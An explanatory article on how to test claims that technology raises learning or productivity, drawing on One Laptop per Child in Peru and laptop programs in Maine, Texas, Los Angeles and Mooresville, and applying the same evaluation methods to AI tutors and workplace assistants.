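# What School Laptop Programs Teach About Testing Claims of AI Gains in Schools and Workplaces

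## Laptop programs, AI productivity claims and how gains are measured

A one-to-one program gives every pupil in a school or district a laptop or tablet. Governments and school districts have run such programs since the early 2000s, in places as different as Maine and rural Peru, mostly in the hope that children with their own computers would learn more. Careful evaluations often found that pupils used computers more but did no better at school. Schools and employers now hear similar promises about artificial intelligence (AI). Enthusiasts expect test scores to rise with AI tutors, which use a large language model to answer and question pupils in ordinary language. They also expect AI assistants to let programmers, office staff and call-centre agents get more done in a day. Laptops and AI differ in ways that limit the comparison, but the methods used to test claims about laptops can be applied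 to AI almost unchanged.

### One Laptop per Child

The theory behind the laptops predates them. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), held that children learn best by building things, which he called constructionism. Papert and Harel (1991), in *Situating Constructionism*, summarised the idea as "learning-by-making" but warned that any short version would trivialise it. Papert traced it to an art room in a Massachusetts junior high school, where he watched pupils carve soap for weeks, looking at one another's work and changing their minds. He wanted maths classes to be more like that, whereas pupils in an ordinary class got small problems, solved them or didn't, and moved on.

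Computers could help children learn mathematics, because a child who wants to make a Lego snake move has to work out some mathematics to do it. Resnick and Brennan (2009), in *Reading responses for Week #2*, highlighted the contrast in Papert's 1980 book *Mindstorms* between a child who programs the computer and a computer that programs the child. Computer-assisted learning (software that sets exercises, adjusts their pace or order, and gives feedback written in advance) is an example of the second, which is not what Papert had in mind.

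Papert and Harel also distinguished a weak claim, that constructionism suits some people better than ordinary teaching, from a strong claim, that it is better for everyone. They thought it was too early for researchers to take up either. Fourteen years later, One Laptop per Child asked governments to spend a great deal of money on the basis of something close to the strong claim. Morgan Ames, who wrote a history of the project, said in *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'* (Jenkins, 2019) that its founder often called it "the life's work of Seymour Papert".

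That founder was Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of MIT's Media Lab. He announced a $100 laptop at the World Economic Forum in January 2005, and in November Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, unveiled a working prototype in Tunis, according to MIT News' *Annan presents prototype $100 laptop at World Summit on Information Society*. The nonprofit would sell the laptops to governments, and schools would give one to each child.

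Shortly before Tunis, Negroponte told an audience at the Carnegie Council in New York that this was "an education project; not a laptop project". He thought putting computers in a special room for an hour a week made as little sense as doing the same with pencils. He would not fix a price, but said it might start around $115 and would then only fall. He spoke of making up to 200 million machines in the second year, while the whole world then made fewer than 50 million laptops a year. Spread over five years, a $100 laptop would cost $20 per child per year, which he thought most countries could afford. His evidence came largely from Maine, where he said truancy had dropped almost to zero and teachers found their pupils more motivated, but both could happen without any change in maths scores.

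Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* that the program reached 40 countries. In rural Peru, they found that pupils were better at using the laptop itself but no better at schoolwork. Sales fell far short of the plan. In *Laptops alone can’t bridge the digital divide*, Ames (2021) counted just under 3 million laptops sold, at a price of at least about $200 each, excluding wiring, support and repairs.

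### What a productivity claim is

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures productivity by comparing an economy's output with the inputs used to produce it. Labor productivity, the most familiar measure, is output per hour worked. A claim that a laptop or an AI tool raises productivity means that people produce or learn more per hour or per dollar when they use it.

Productivity is output per unit of input, such as time or money, so more output doesn't always mean higher productivity. If pupils with a tutoring program learn more maths because they now do an extra hour of it every day, they may be learning no more per hour, and an extra hour with a textbook might have done as well. Accounting for cost can also change which program looks better. Kraft (2020), who studied the results of 747 randomised trials in education, compared free school breakfasts with intensive individualised tutoring.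 Tutoring had about two and a half times as large an effect on maths scores, but it cost more than $2,500 a year per pupil, against $50 to $200 for breakfast. Even at $200, breakfast had roughly five times the effect per dollar.

Learning and output need different tests because schools and firms want different things from the same piece of work. If an AI assistant drafts a reply that solves a customer's problem, the firm gets the result it wants, whether or not the agent who sent the reply could have written it alone. But a pupil's essay on the causes of the First World War is valuable only if the pupil learns about the war or improves as a writer by working on it. If an AI writes the essay, the pupil may learn little or nothing, even if the essay is excellent.

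For a worker, it is reasonable to begin with assisted performance, meaning how well someone does a task while the AI is available. For a pupil, the usual test is unassisted performance, meaning how well the same person does later without it. Unassisted tests are useful because someone who cannot do a task at all is badly placed to notice when the AI has done it wrong, and because a school that tests only with AI cannot tell what the pupil contributed. The objection that these tests are artificial, since today's pupils will have AI for the rest of their lives, has some merit, as it did with calculators. The distinction between workers and pupils is also imperfect, because a firm that hires trainees is paying partly for the skill they will have in five years.

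### Five steps from access to results

Five steps separate buying a tool from benefiting from it, and people who make claims about a tool do not always say which step they mean.

| Step | In a school | At work |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Pupils have a laptop or an account with an AI tutor | Staff have a licence |
| Use | Pupils work with it, for some purpose and some number of hours | Staff turn to it for some of their tasks |
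| Assisted performance | Exercises solved with the tool on | Drafts or code written with the tool on |
| Retained skill or finished output | Scores on a later test without the tool | Resolved customer cases, released software |
| Results for the school or firm | Graduation rates, cost per pupil | Revenue, costs, staffing |

A claim that holds for access to laptops may not hold for their use, as Paraguay's laptop project shows. Ames describes a project with 10,000 laptops, teacher trainers for every school and a full-time repair team, which was far more support than most such projects had. Even so, after one year about 15 percent of pupils had a laptop too broken to use. Most teachers soon gave up on using the laptops in class, and two-thirds of pupils had no interest in them outside school either. Three years later, well over half the laptops were beyond use, which also undermines Negroponte's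 figure of $20 a year, since it assumed every machine would last five years.

A programmer may write code in half the time while colleagues take longer to review it, so the software comes out no sooner. Or support agents may resolve more cases per hour at a firm with no more cases to resolve. The firm then gains only if it cuts staff or gives the agents other useful work.

A program's effects tend to shrink on the way to its final outcome, even when every step works. Kraft advises readers to picture the chain of events between a program and an outcome, and to expect smaller effects further down it. Coaching for teachers, for instance, has a much larger effect on how they teach (0.47 standard deviations, a unit explained below) than on what their pupils achieve (0.18). Announcements tend to report the earliest steps, which are easy to count. When a campaign in Oakland, California, gave out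 29,000 laptops during the pandemic, Ames found that its press releases dealt almost entirely with how many it had distributed.

### Finding out what would have happened anyway

Test scores and sales change for many reasons. To attribute a change to a tool, researchers need a credible estimate of what would have happened without it.

The cleanest way to get a fair comparison is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool. A ministry with enough laptops for 100 schools could choose them at random from a list of 200, then compare scores in the two groups two years later. The groups would differ only by chance and by the laptops, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance alone is likely to produce.

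Often there was no lottery, so researchers use a quasi-experiment, which imitates one using the timing of a rollout or a cut-off rule. The World Bank's *Research design for impact evaluation* describes the two most common types. One, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group that received the program with the change in a group that didn't. Suppose average scores rise from 500 to 512 in a district that hands out tablets and from 490 to 498 in a neighbouring district that doesn't. Scores in the first district would probably have risen by eight points anyway, so the estimated effect of the tablets is four points. This works only if the two districts would otherwise have improved at the same rate, an assumption called parallel trends. If the tablet district also hired better maths teachers that year, part of the four-point gain is due to them.

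A cut-off design (or regression discontinuity) uses a rule about who qualifies. If a state gives tablets to every school where at least 60 percent of pupils get free meals, schools at 59 and 61 percent are nearly alike, but only the school at 61 percent has tablets. Researchers compare schools just above and below the cut-off. They have to assume that head teachers could not manipulate their own figure to qualify. The results apply to schools near 60 percent, and a school at 95 percent might respond quite differently.

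Whatever the study design, the measured effect of a tool can depend heavily on the comparison condition, meaning what the group without the tool did instead. Suppose pupils with an AI tutor beat pupils in ordinary lessons by 0.15 standard deviations, but beat pupils who did the same exercises on the same software without the AI by only 0.02. Nearly all of the gain would then come from the exercises rather than the AI. Kraft gives a real example from preschool education, where the Perry Preschool trial found larger effects than the later Head Start study partly because nearly all of Perry's comparison children stayed at home, while most of Head Start's went to another centre. In workplace studies, staff in the comparison group often quietly use their own AI accounts, which makes the comparison less reliable.

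### Reading the size of an effect

Tests have arbitrary scales, so researchers convert a gain in points into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread around the average:

effect size = (average with the tool − average without it) / standard deviation of scores

If scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 100 points, and pupils with a tutor average 510 while pupils without one average 500, the effect is 0.10 SD. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

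It is a typical effect, even though it sounds very small. It is the median in Kraft's trials, and the Center for Global Development's *How Big Are the Impacts of International Education Interventions?* reports the same median for trials in low- and middle-income countries. Kraft suggests calling anything under 0.05 SD small, 0.05 to 0.20 medium, and 0.20 or more large. These labels need some care because tests that researchers write to match what a program taught often produce effects two to four times as large as broad state tests do. Converting effects to "months of learning" is popular but worse, because young children improve so much faster than teenagers. By Kraft's arithmetic, the same 0.20 SD in maths is under two months for a second grader and more than seven for a ninth grader. Researchers who study work can mostly avoid these problems because measures such as cases resolved per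 hour are already meaningful.

Every estimate should come with a confidence interval, a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well if the assumptions behind the analysis hold. Suppose a trial of a tutor yields an estimate of 0.06 SD with a 95 percent interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data fit a gain of 0.12 SD about as well as they fit zero, so a report of "no significant effect" would mislead the many readers who take it to mean that the tutor did nothing. An interval from −0.02 to 0.03 would be evidence against any gain large enough to be worth paying for. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that about 95 percent of such intervals will contain the true effect over many valid studies, but that this is not the probability that a particular interval contains it.

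### Take-up, and how 0.20 becomes 0.06

Take-up is the share of people offered a tool who use it, and how much they use it. It is among the most useful numbers in this field for explaining disappointing results.

Take a district that offers an AI tutor to 1,000 pupils chosen by lottery. Three hundred use it regularly, and regular use raises their scores by 0.20 SD. The other 700 hardly log in and gain nothing. The average gain across everyone offered the tutor is:

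0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.06 SD

This is the effect of offering the tutor, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. On Kraft's scale, the effect falls from large to barely medium, and the average pupil moves to about the 52nd percentile instead of the 58th. The tutor is as good as before, but the effect is smaller because most pupils didn't use it.

Comparing the 300 users with everyone else would avoid the dilution, but it could overstate the tutor's effect because those 300 chose to log in every week. Pupils who do that are likely to be keener, or to have parents who remind them, and they might well have pulled ahead without the tutor.

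The better approach is to reverse the calculation and divide the offer's effect, 0.06 SD, by the take-up rate, 0.30, which gives an effect on users of 0.20 SD. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* explains the assumptions this requires, including that the offer has no effect on pupils who don't take it up. That assumption fails if teachers reorganise lessons around the tutor and everyone in the room benefits, or if users distract their neighbours.

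The calculation above also assumes that nobody in the comparison group uses the tutor. If 10 percent of that group use it regularly, the offer has raised regular use by only 20 percentage points, and the effect should be calculated as 0.06 / 0.20, or 0.30 SD. This also assumes that no pupil would use the tutor only if the district did not offer it.

Dividing by 0.30 assumes that pupils either use the tutor regularly or don't use it at all, but some log in only twice, for a fortnight, or before a test. Suppose 400 of the 700 others used the tutor a little and gained 0.05 SD each. The effect of the offer rises to 0.08 SD, and dividing by 0.30 now gives 0.27 SD, which credits regular users with the occasional users' gains. An evaluator who sets a high bar for "regular use" can therefore report a larger effect on users without any pupil having learned more.

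Dividing by the share of pupils who used the tutor does not make weak evidence stronger either, because it widens the interval too. An interval of 0.00 to 0.12 for the offer becomes 0.00 to 0.40 for users. The result covers only the pupils who used the tutor because of the offer, so it does not show what the other 700 would gain if the school made them log in. A superintendent who is paying for all 1,000 accounts should look first at the 0.06 effect of the offer, while the 0.20 effect for users is of more interest to a parent whose child would use the tutor.

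## Peru: ten years of One Laptop per Child in rural schools

Peru bought about 902,000 One Laptop per Child machines, more than any other country. The program began in 2008 with 40,000 laptops for about 500 schools in the poorest parts of the country (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024, *Laptops in the Long-Run*). Peru also offers the best evidence on the laptops' effects, because a lottery determined which of several hundred rural schools received them and researchers followed the pupils for a decade.

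Each laptop cost about $200, while Peru spent roughly $460 a year on each primary pupil. It came with about 200 e-books and 39 applications, including a word processor, a calculator, Sudoku, tools for making music and three programming environments. Schools without electricity got solar panels. The laptops had no internet connection and could not run Windows software, so pupils could not install video games. Teachers were supposed to take a one-week, 40-hour course on operating the laptops and teaching with them.

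### The lottery

The lottery covered 956 rural public primary schools in the poorest districts of each region. All were multigrade, meaning some teachers taught several grades at once. Researchers grouped the schools by region, size and the share of pupils who were old for their grade. They then drew lots within each group, which gave 567 schools laptops and left 389 without.

The government departed from the draw in two ways. It gave laptops to all 105 one-teacher schools, including those that had lost the draw, leaving no comparison group for them. It also decided to give laptops to the losing schools in a shorter study of 320 schools once that study ended in 2011. Excluding both sets leaves 531 schools (956 − 105 − 320) for the long study, of which 296 had won laptops and 235 had not.

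Among the remaining 531 schools, chance still separated winners from losers. Dropping schools after a lottery can bias the comparison, for instance if the losing schools with the most determined head teachers leave. But the researchers dropped one-teacher schools whether they had won or lost, and the 320 schools had entered the shorter study as whole groups from the original draw. Before the laptops arrived, second graders in both sets of schools had similar test scores, and both sets had about two computers per 100 pupils. By the end of 2009, the winning schools had about one laptop per pupil.

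### Results after 15 months

*Technology and child development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017), the shorter study, analysed 318 schools after 15 months. The program had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18. Pupils used computers much more at school and at home, but did no better on tests of maths and language.

The evidence on more general abilities was less clear. In *Technology and Child Development*, an earlier version of the paper, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012) reported gains on three cognitive tests. One was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which children choose the shape that completes a pattern. The others measured verbal fluency (how many words a child can list starting with a given letter) and coding (how fast a child can match symbols to digits). By 2017 the researchers called the evidence for cognitive gains "inconclusive".

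Fifteen months is a short time to judge a change in how schools teach. Teachers might need years to work out how to use a laptop for every child, and a pupil who gets used to computers at eight might not benefit until 16. Cueto and colleagues designed the long study to look for both late effects.

### Ten years of test scores and school records

Until 2016, Peru gave annual maths and reading tests to second graders in schools with at least five of them. Cueto and colleagues compared the eight cohorts from 2009 to 2016. Across all eight, laptop schools scored 0.04 SD lower in maths and 0.06 SD lower in reading, and neither gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95 percent confidence intervals exclude gains above 0.05 SD in maths and 0.03 SD in reading, so any gain was small on Kraft's scale. The intervals also extend down to about −0.14 SD, so the data fit moderate harm better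 than moderate benefit.

No second grader had used the laptops for more than about two school years, so these scores can show whether schools got better at teaching with laptops, but not how growing up with one affects a child. If a school was learning to teach with laptops, its 2016 cohort should have done better than its 2009 cohort. The estimated effect on maths scores was −0.05 SD in 2009 and −0.09 SD in 2016, with no clear trend in between. The later estimates are less precise because average enrolment fell from 61 pupils to 38 and the number of schools in the exam fell from 360 to 220. The fall was similar in both groups, and leaving out the last years hardly changes the pooled result.

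Pupils in laptop schools were also slightly more likely to repeat a year. In the comparison schools, 86.9 percent of pupils moved up to the next grade, and the share was 1.0 percentage point lower in the laptop schools. From second grade on, children in Peru repeat a year if they fail both Spanish and maths and then fail a summer recovery course. Teachers decide who fails, so the difference could reflect weaker work or a change in grading. Under some other reasonable ways of counting pupils, the difference shrinks to 0.8 points and is no longer statistically significant.

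Enrolment records let Cueto and colleagues follow individual children through secondary school and, for the oldest cohort, to university. In 2024 they reported these differences:

| Outcome | Comparison schools | Difference in laptop schools |
|---|---|---|
| Finished primary school on time | 69.6% | −2.2 points |
| Finished primary school at all | 95.7% | −0.2 points |
| Finished secondary school on time | 66.4% | −3.1 points |
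| Applied to university on time | 16.8% | −2.3 points |
| Enrolled in university on time | 6.0% | −1.1 points |

If these differences are real, the laptops delayed some pupils without making them drop out of primary school. The university figures cover one cohort of 3,750 pupils, and only about 200 of them enrolled, so a real change in either direction could easily go undetected. Eighth-grade exam scores were almost the same in the two groups, although the researchers could match only 48 percent of second graders to an eighth-grade score.

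### The 2013 survey

In November 2013, four years in, Cueto and colleagues surveyed 70 laptop schools and 70 comparison schools to find out where the program had gone wrong. Training was the first weak point. Only about 63 percent of teachers in laptop schools said they had received training on the laptop, compared with 28 percent in comparison schools.

The extra training did not clearly make teachers better with computers either. Teachers in laptop schools scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on a test of the laptop itself but lower on tests of ordinary PCs and the internet. Because the sample had fewer than 170 teachers, the true effect on the laptop test could plausibly be anything from a small loss to a gain of nearly half a standard deviation. The survey therefore cannot establish whether the training worked.

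Teachers in comparison schools used computers in class for 3.7 hours a week, and teachers in laptop schools used them for only 0.8 hours more. In maths the difference was about 15 minutes a week. Those extra minutes would have had to be remarkably effective to show up in exam scores. Laptop schools had far more machines, but by then more than 80 percent of comparison schools owned at least one of the same laptops, and about 60 percent had a desktop.

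The 0.8 hours is a rough estimate, and the difference may have been larger earlier. Cristia and colleagues found substantial increases in use after 15 months in the schools they studied, before most comparison schools had any laptops.

Pupils in the laptop schools did learn to use the laptop, scoring about 0.4 SD higher than pupils in comparison schools on a test of laptop skills. They scored 0.17 SD higher on a test of ordinary PC skills, though this difference was only marginally significant, and were no better at using the internet. In the week before the survey, 52 percent of pupils in comparison schools had used a computer at school for entertainment, and the share was 14 percentage points higher in laptop schools. Academic use was 10 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

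On an index of the three cognitive tests, pupils in laptop schools were 0.14 SD ahead, a difference that could again be due to chance. Most of the difference came from verbal fluency. On Raven's matrices, the difference was only 0.05 SD, so the gain the earlier team reported in 2012 did not clearly reappear.

### Multiple testing

Several of the schooling figures look like bad news for the program, but how seriously to take them depends partly on how many outcomes the researchers examined. By convention, researchers call a result significant if a gap at least that large would arise less than 5 percent of the time when the program has no effect. That probability is the p-value. For a single outcome, the convention allows a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For seven independent outcomes, the risk of at least one false alarm is:

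1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30

If a program has no effect, testing 20 independent outcomes at the 5 percent significance level gives about a 64 percent chance of at least one false positive. Cueto and colleagues had seven measures of how far and how fast pupils got through school. These measures were related, since a child who finishes primary school late will usually finish secondary school late too, but the chance of at least one false positive was still higher than 5 percent.

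One remedy is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results a researcher declares significant. A simple version of the method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each one by the number of tests divided by its rank to get a q-value. A p-value of 0.05 that ranks second out of seven becomes a q-value of 0.05 × 7/2, or 0.175. Cueto and colleagues calculated a q-value of 0.134 for finishing primary school on time and the same value for finishing secondary school on time. Counting those results as findings means accepting a standard under which about 13 percent of findings would be false alarms, while researchers usually accept no more than 5 or 10 percent.

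The researchers' account of school completion changed as they gave this problem more weight. The abstract that the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) posted in October 2024 for *Laptops in the Long-Run* reported "negative and significant effects" on finishing primary and secondary school on time. In the body of the working paper, Cueto and colleagues advised caution because of the q-values. In January 2025, IDB's *Handing Out Laptops Is Not Enough to Improve Student Learning* still reported lower on-time completion and speculated that pupils' use of the laptops for entertainment might explain it.

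VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (April 2025) reduced the results to two measures, an average of all the exams and completed years of schooling. Running two statistical tests instead of a dozen or more makes a false positive much less likely. Both estimates were negative, and neither was significant. The final article, *Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, December 2025), reported no significant effects on primary or secondary completion.

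The estimates had hardly changed. Cueto and colleagues' 2026 summary put the drop in on-time primary completion at 2.1 points, compared with 2.2 in the working paper. The later wording is more careful, but it does not show that the laptops delayed nobody. Before any correction, the 95 percent interval for on-time completion ran from a drop of almost zero to one of more than four points, and a drop of about two points is still the best single estimate. The fall in yearly grade progression, which comes from separate school records, held up a little better and was just significant at the 10 percent level after correction, according to VoxDev. Supporters of the program can take little comfort from the correction, because all seven estimates for school completion and university were negative to begin with.

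Splitting the sample into subgroups further multiplies the number of tests. Among children whose caregivers had not finished primary school, fourth graders from laptop schools scored 0.46 SD lower in maths. That would be a very large loss if it held for poor families generally, but the figure comes from one cohort. In eighth grade, where the data cover other cohorts, children from similar families scored 0.08 SD higher if they came from laptop schools.

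### Laptops in the comparison schools

One objection to the long study is that the comparison schools got laptops too. From 2011 the government sent some to other rural schools, and by 2019 the comparison schools had 0.4 laptops per pupil. Meanwhile, some of the laptops in the laptop schools broke or were lost. Both changes reduced the difference in laptop access between the two groups, which could hide a benefit.

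The difference in laptop access between the two groups was less than one per pupil, but this probably did not hide a much larger effect. From 2009 to 2016, the laptop schools had on average about 0.87 more program laptops per pupil than the comparison schools. If the effect is proportional to laptops per pupil, a difference of one full laptop per pupil would raise the largest maths gain consistent with the data from 0.05 SD to just under 0.06 SD (0.05/0.87).

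The effect may not be proportional to the number of laptops. If a class gets most of the benefit from a few shared laptops, most comparison schools had that benefit too by 2012, when 80 percent of them had at least one. The first two years offer a cleaner comparison, since only 1 percent of comparison schools had any of these laptops in 2009 and 11 percent in 2010. The maths estimates for those years were −0.05 and −0.10 SD, with wide margins of error. Cueto and colleagues also found that their results held for the early years and the older cohorts, when the gap in laptops was widest.

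A more serious objection is that Peru tested laptops without proper teaching support. In its January 2025 article, the IDB contrasts Peru with a program in Chile, where disadvantaged fourth graders had two 90-minute maths sessions a week in a computer lab. Outside coordinators helped the teachers, and the software followed the national curriculum. Pupils learned maths about 50 percent faster. Support may well explain the difference, but Chile also had different software and a fixed timetable for using it. The Peruvian lottery had no group of schools with both laptops and thorough support, so it cannot show whether better support would have changed the result. It does show what a government can expect from laptops with about as much support as Peru provided.

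### Internet at home in Lima

The rural laptops also had no internet access, which many people would consider the main reason to own a laptop. Two linked experiments in Lima tested laptops at home, first without an internet connection and then with one. In mid-2011, researchers used lotteries to give laptops to four students in each class at 14 low-achieving public primary schools. The students could use the laptops at home but could not bring them to school.

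Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues (2013) found in *Home Computers and Child Outcomes* that children who won a laptop became almost one standard deviation better at using it, but no better at using Windows PCs or the internet. Children who had no computer before the experiment improved on Raven's matrices, but the sample as a whole showed no significant gain, so this is another subgroup result to treat with care.

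A year later the researchers held a second lottery among the winners and offered 354 of them free high-speed internet at home. They also offered training sessions and a manual that pointed children to Wikipedia and to Khan Academy, a free site with lessons and exercises. *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?* (Malamud, Cueto and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of tests given about five months later. Children with a laptop and internet were 0.33 SD better at using the internet than children who had won nothing. They did no better in maths or reading, and the researchers could rule out a gain above 0.08 SD on the two subjects combined. A second round of tests, eight to nine months after the internet was connected, again found no gain.

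Records from 290 of the laptops suggest why. Soon after the lottery, children opened them on about 40 percent of days, but by December 2011 that had fallen to 16 percent. Internet access increased use again, but it later declined. Children went online for entertainment and communication on more days than for learning, and the most popular sites were Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. In time diaries, children with a laptop and internet reported spending about 13 more minutes a day on a computer than children with neither, and eight fewer minutes on homework, though they may have finished it faster.

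In Lima, however, about 54 percent of the children who won nothing had a computer at home, and at least 40 percent had the internet. The offer raised the share with home internet by only about 30 percentage points. If any benefit came entirely through the connection, the upper limit of 0.08 SD for everyone offered it implies an upper limit of about 0.27 SD (0.08/0.30) for children who had internet only because of the offer. The study by Malamud and colleagues is therefore good evidence against a large average benefit from such a giveaway in Lima, but much weaker evidence about children in villages with no other way to get online.

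### Internet at school

School internet seems to have helped students more than home internet did. In *Dynamic Impacts of School-Based Internet Access on Student Learning*, Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho (2023) studied a national program that connected Peruvian primary schools in different years. Their quasi-experiment compared second graders in the same school before and after it got the internet, using other schools to account for changes that affected all schools.

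In the working paper, Kho, Lakdawala and Nakasone (2021) used the scores of about 2.3 million pupils in 23,318 schools. The gains were only 0.028 SD in maths and 0.018 SD in reading in the first year after connection, but reached 0.111 SD and 0.063 SD after five years. Even a good trial with a few hundred schools would probably miss an effect of 0.03 SD. Lakdawala and colleagues note that the short-run estimates alone would have led to different conclusions.

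As in the laptop study, each child took the test only once, in second grade. A second grader in a school that had been online for five years had spent about two of those years there, so the growth in scores comes from schools getting better at using the connection. By the fifth year, schools were 30 percent more likely to have a teacher with formal computer training than before they were connected. Kho and colleagues see that as part of how the internet raised scores. That is reasonable, but it means the 0.111 SD measures the combined effect of the internet and new staff, and a school that bought only the connection might gain less.

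Because schools were not connected by lottery, the result also depends on the assumption that scores in connected schools would otherwise have followed the same trend as scores in other schools. Connected schools tended to be larger and better equipped, so they might have pulled ahead anyway. Kho and colleagues found no significant trend in scores before connection, and the results held after they controlled for computers per pupil and for different trends in different districts. Maths scores, though, were already rising by 0.008 SD a year relative to other schools. That trend was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but over five years it would add up to 0.04 SD, more than a third of the gain. After the researchers allowed for it, maths scores still grew by an extra 0.013 SD a year after connection. Reading scores had no such earlier trend, and they grew by an extra 0.011 SD a year.

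Compared with these results, the laptop trial's findings give little support to the idea that schools only needed more time. The trial's pooled maths estimate rules out an average gain close to 0.111 SD. A gain in only the last years is harder to exclude, because the maths interval for 2016 alone runs from about −0.31 to 0.13 SD. But scores in the connected schools rose steadily from the start, and the laptop schools showed no such pattern. Cueto and colleagues suggest that the internet itself, or differences in the schools or the methods, may explain the contrast. Staffing may also explain it, since the connected schools gradually hired teachers who knew how to use computers, while the laptop schools mostly relied on a week-long course that many of their teachers said they never received.

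## One-to-one programs in Maine, Texas, Los Angeles, North Carolina and Sweden

Peru sent its laptops to poor villages with no internet access and little support for teachers, so its results may not apply to schools in Texas or Sweden. Programs in richer places usually had wireless networks, technicians and more training, and some had better results, particularly in maths. But none of the programs in this section used a lottery to decide who got the devices, so the credibility of each result depends on what the researchers compared the laptop schools with.

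### Maine

In 2002 Maine began giving every seventh and eighth grader a laptop, and it also provided wireless networks for schools and training for teachers. This was the program that had impressed Negroponte. Because the whole state took part, evaluators had no Maine schools without laptops for comparison, so they compared eighth graders' scores from before and after the program began.

Writing scores rose by a third of a standard deviation, according to *One-To-One Technology and Student Outcomes* (Hull and Duch, 2017), which is a large gain on Kraft's scale. ASCD, an association of educators, says scores "edged up" and reports what is probably the same gain as 3.44 points on a test with an 80-point range. Both descriptions can be right if the standard deviation was about ten points.

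The evaluators found little change in other subjects after five years. They speculated that the state test did not measure the technology skills students learned with the laptops. That may be true, but the same could be said of any disappointing result, and only a separate test of those skills would settle it. New writing lessons or a stronger year group could also have contributed to the gain in writing scores, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from that of the laptops.

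### Texas

Texas did have a comparison group. Starting in 2004, the state spent more than $20 million of federal money on "technology immersion" in high-need middle schools, which competed for the grants. Each pupil and teacher got a laptop, and the schools got software, online lessons and tests, teacher training and technical support. *Evaluation of the Texas Technology Immersion Pilot* (Shapley, Sheehan and colleagues, 2009) compared 21 of these schools with 21 similar ones over four years. About two-thirds of the pupils were poor.

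Their final estimates, in standard deviations, cover three year groups:

| Pupils | Time in the program | Reading | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh graders | Two years | +0.02 | +0.16 |
| Eighth graders | Three years | +0.07 | +0.20 |
| Ninth graders | Middle school, then mostly high schools without laptops | +0.08 | +0.13 |

The maths gains for seventh and eighth graders were statistically significant. Few school programs raise scores by as much as 0.20 SD. The ninth graders' maths gain was not significant, and their reading gain was only marginally significant. In writing, pupils in the laptop schools scored slightly lower in all three year groups, by 0.03 to 0.09 SD. Those differences could be due to chance, or to pupils who were used to typing having to take the test on paper.

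Pupils in the laptop schools also had fewer disciplinary actions in every year of the study. In the fourth year, eighth graders averaged 0.54 each, against 0.76 in the comparison schools, and seventh graders averaged 0.45 against 0.71, roughly a third fewer. Technology skills also improved faster in the laptop schools, where poor pupils caught up with better-off pupils in the comparison schools. The researchers relied on surveys for part of their evidence, so some of this improvement may be confidence rather than skill. Attendance was about half a day a year lower in the laptop schools for the first three years.

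The maths result is hard to explain because maths teachers had their pupils use technology considerably less often than teachers of English, science or social studies did. Pupils may have gained from using the laptops at home. Shapley and colleagues found that home use for schoolwork predicted test scores better than the other kinds of access and use they measured, but conscientious pupils probably do more homework on any device. Among poor seventh graders, nearly all of the maths gap arose because pupils in the comparison schools lost ground. The laptops may have protected pupils from a wider decline, or something may have gone wrong in the comparison schools.

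The two sets of schools did not differ significantly at the start, but with 21 schools on each side, a fairly large difference can fail to reach significance. Schools that win a competitive grant may also have more energetic principals. Two other problems probably made the program look weaker than it was. By the fourth year, 17 percent of seventh graders in the comparison schools had laptops too. Only a quarter of the immersion schools had put the model substantially into practice, partly because the laptops were ageing and some schools had moved them onto shared carts or stopped pupils from taking them home.

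### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles school board approved its first big purchase of iPads in June 2013. The tablets came with a digital curriculum from the publisher Pearson, and the district planned to give one to each of its roughly 650,000 pupils, at a cost of more than $1 billion including wireless networks. In August 2014 the superintendent, John Deasy, halted the contract after newly released emails showed contact with Apple and Pearson before bidding opened.

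The American Institutes for Research, which the district had hired to evaluate the rollout, visited 245 classrooms in the first year and saw one teacher using the Pearson curriculum. If the visits were even roughly representative, very few lessons used it. The evaluation covered delivery and use, and the district stopped buying tablets before anyone could seriously estimate the effect on test scores. The Los Angeles program therefore barely tested whether tablets help children learn, though it is often called a failed experiment in giving children tablets.

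### Mooresville, North Carolina

Mooresville is a small city district north of Charlotte, with about 5,800 pupils. It gave laptops to its high school and one intermediate school in August 2008 and to everyone else in grades 4 to 12 a year later. By 2011 it was a national model. Education Week (2011) reported that the share of pupils proficient in all core subjects had risen from 68 to 88 percent since the program began. If scores follow a bell curve, that means the average rose by about 0.7 SD, which would be an extraordinarily large gain.

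Hull and Duch checked Mooresville's gain with a difference-in-differences study that compared its pupils in grades 4 to 8 with pupils in neighbouring counties. They found no sign that any of the neighbouring districts had a large device program of its own. Most of the gain disappeared in this comparison. According to The Hechinger Report, scores in the neighbouring counties rose by about as much as Mooresville's in the first three years.

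A real gain in maths seems to remain. In the 2017 working paper, it grew from 0.09 SD in 2010 to 0.17 SD by 2013. Hull and Duch's 2018 article showed less growth, from 0.11 SD in the short term to 0.13 SD in the medium term, according to *New Study Shows 1-to-1 Technology Improves Student Achievement in Math Over Time* (Genota, 2018). The Hechinger Report dates the first gains to 2012, so the early figure is less certain, but in both accounts pupils were ahead in maths at the end. A gain of 0.13 SD would raise a 68 percent pass rate to about 73 percent. The evidence for reading was mixed.

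The program cost about $1 per pupil per day, or some $180 over a school year, excluding infrastructure. The district paid for nearly all of it by spending less on things like printed textbooks and computer labs. On Kraft's scale, the maths gain was a medium effect at a low cost, although it took four or five years to reach full size.

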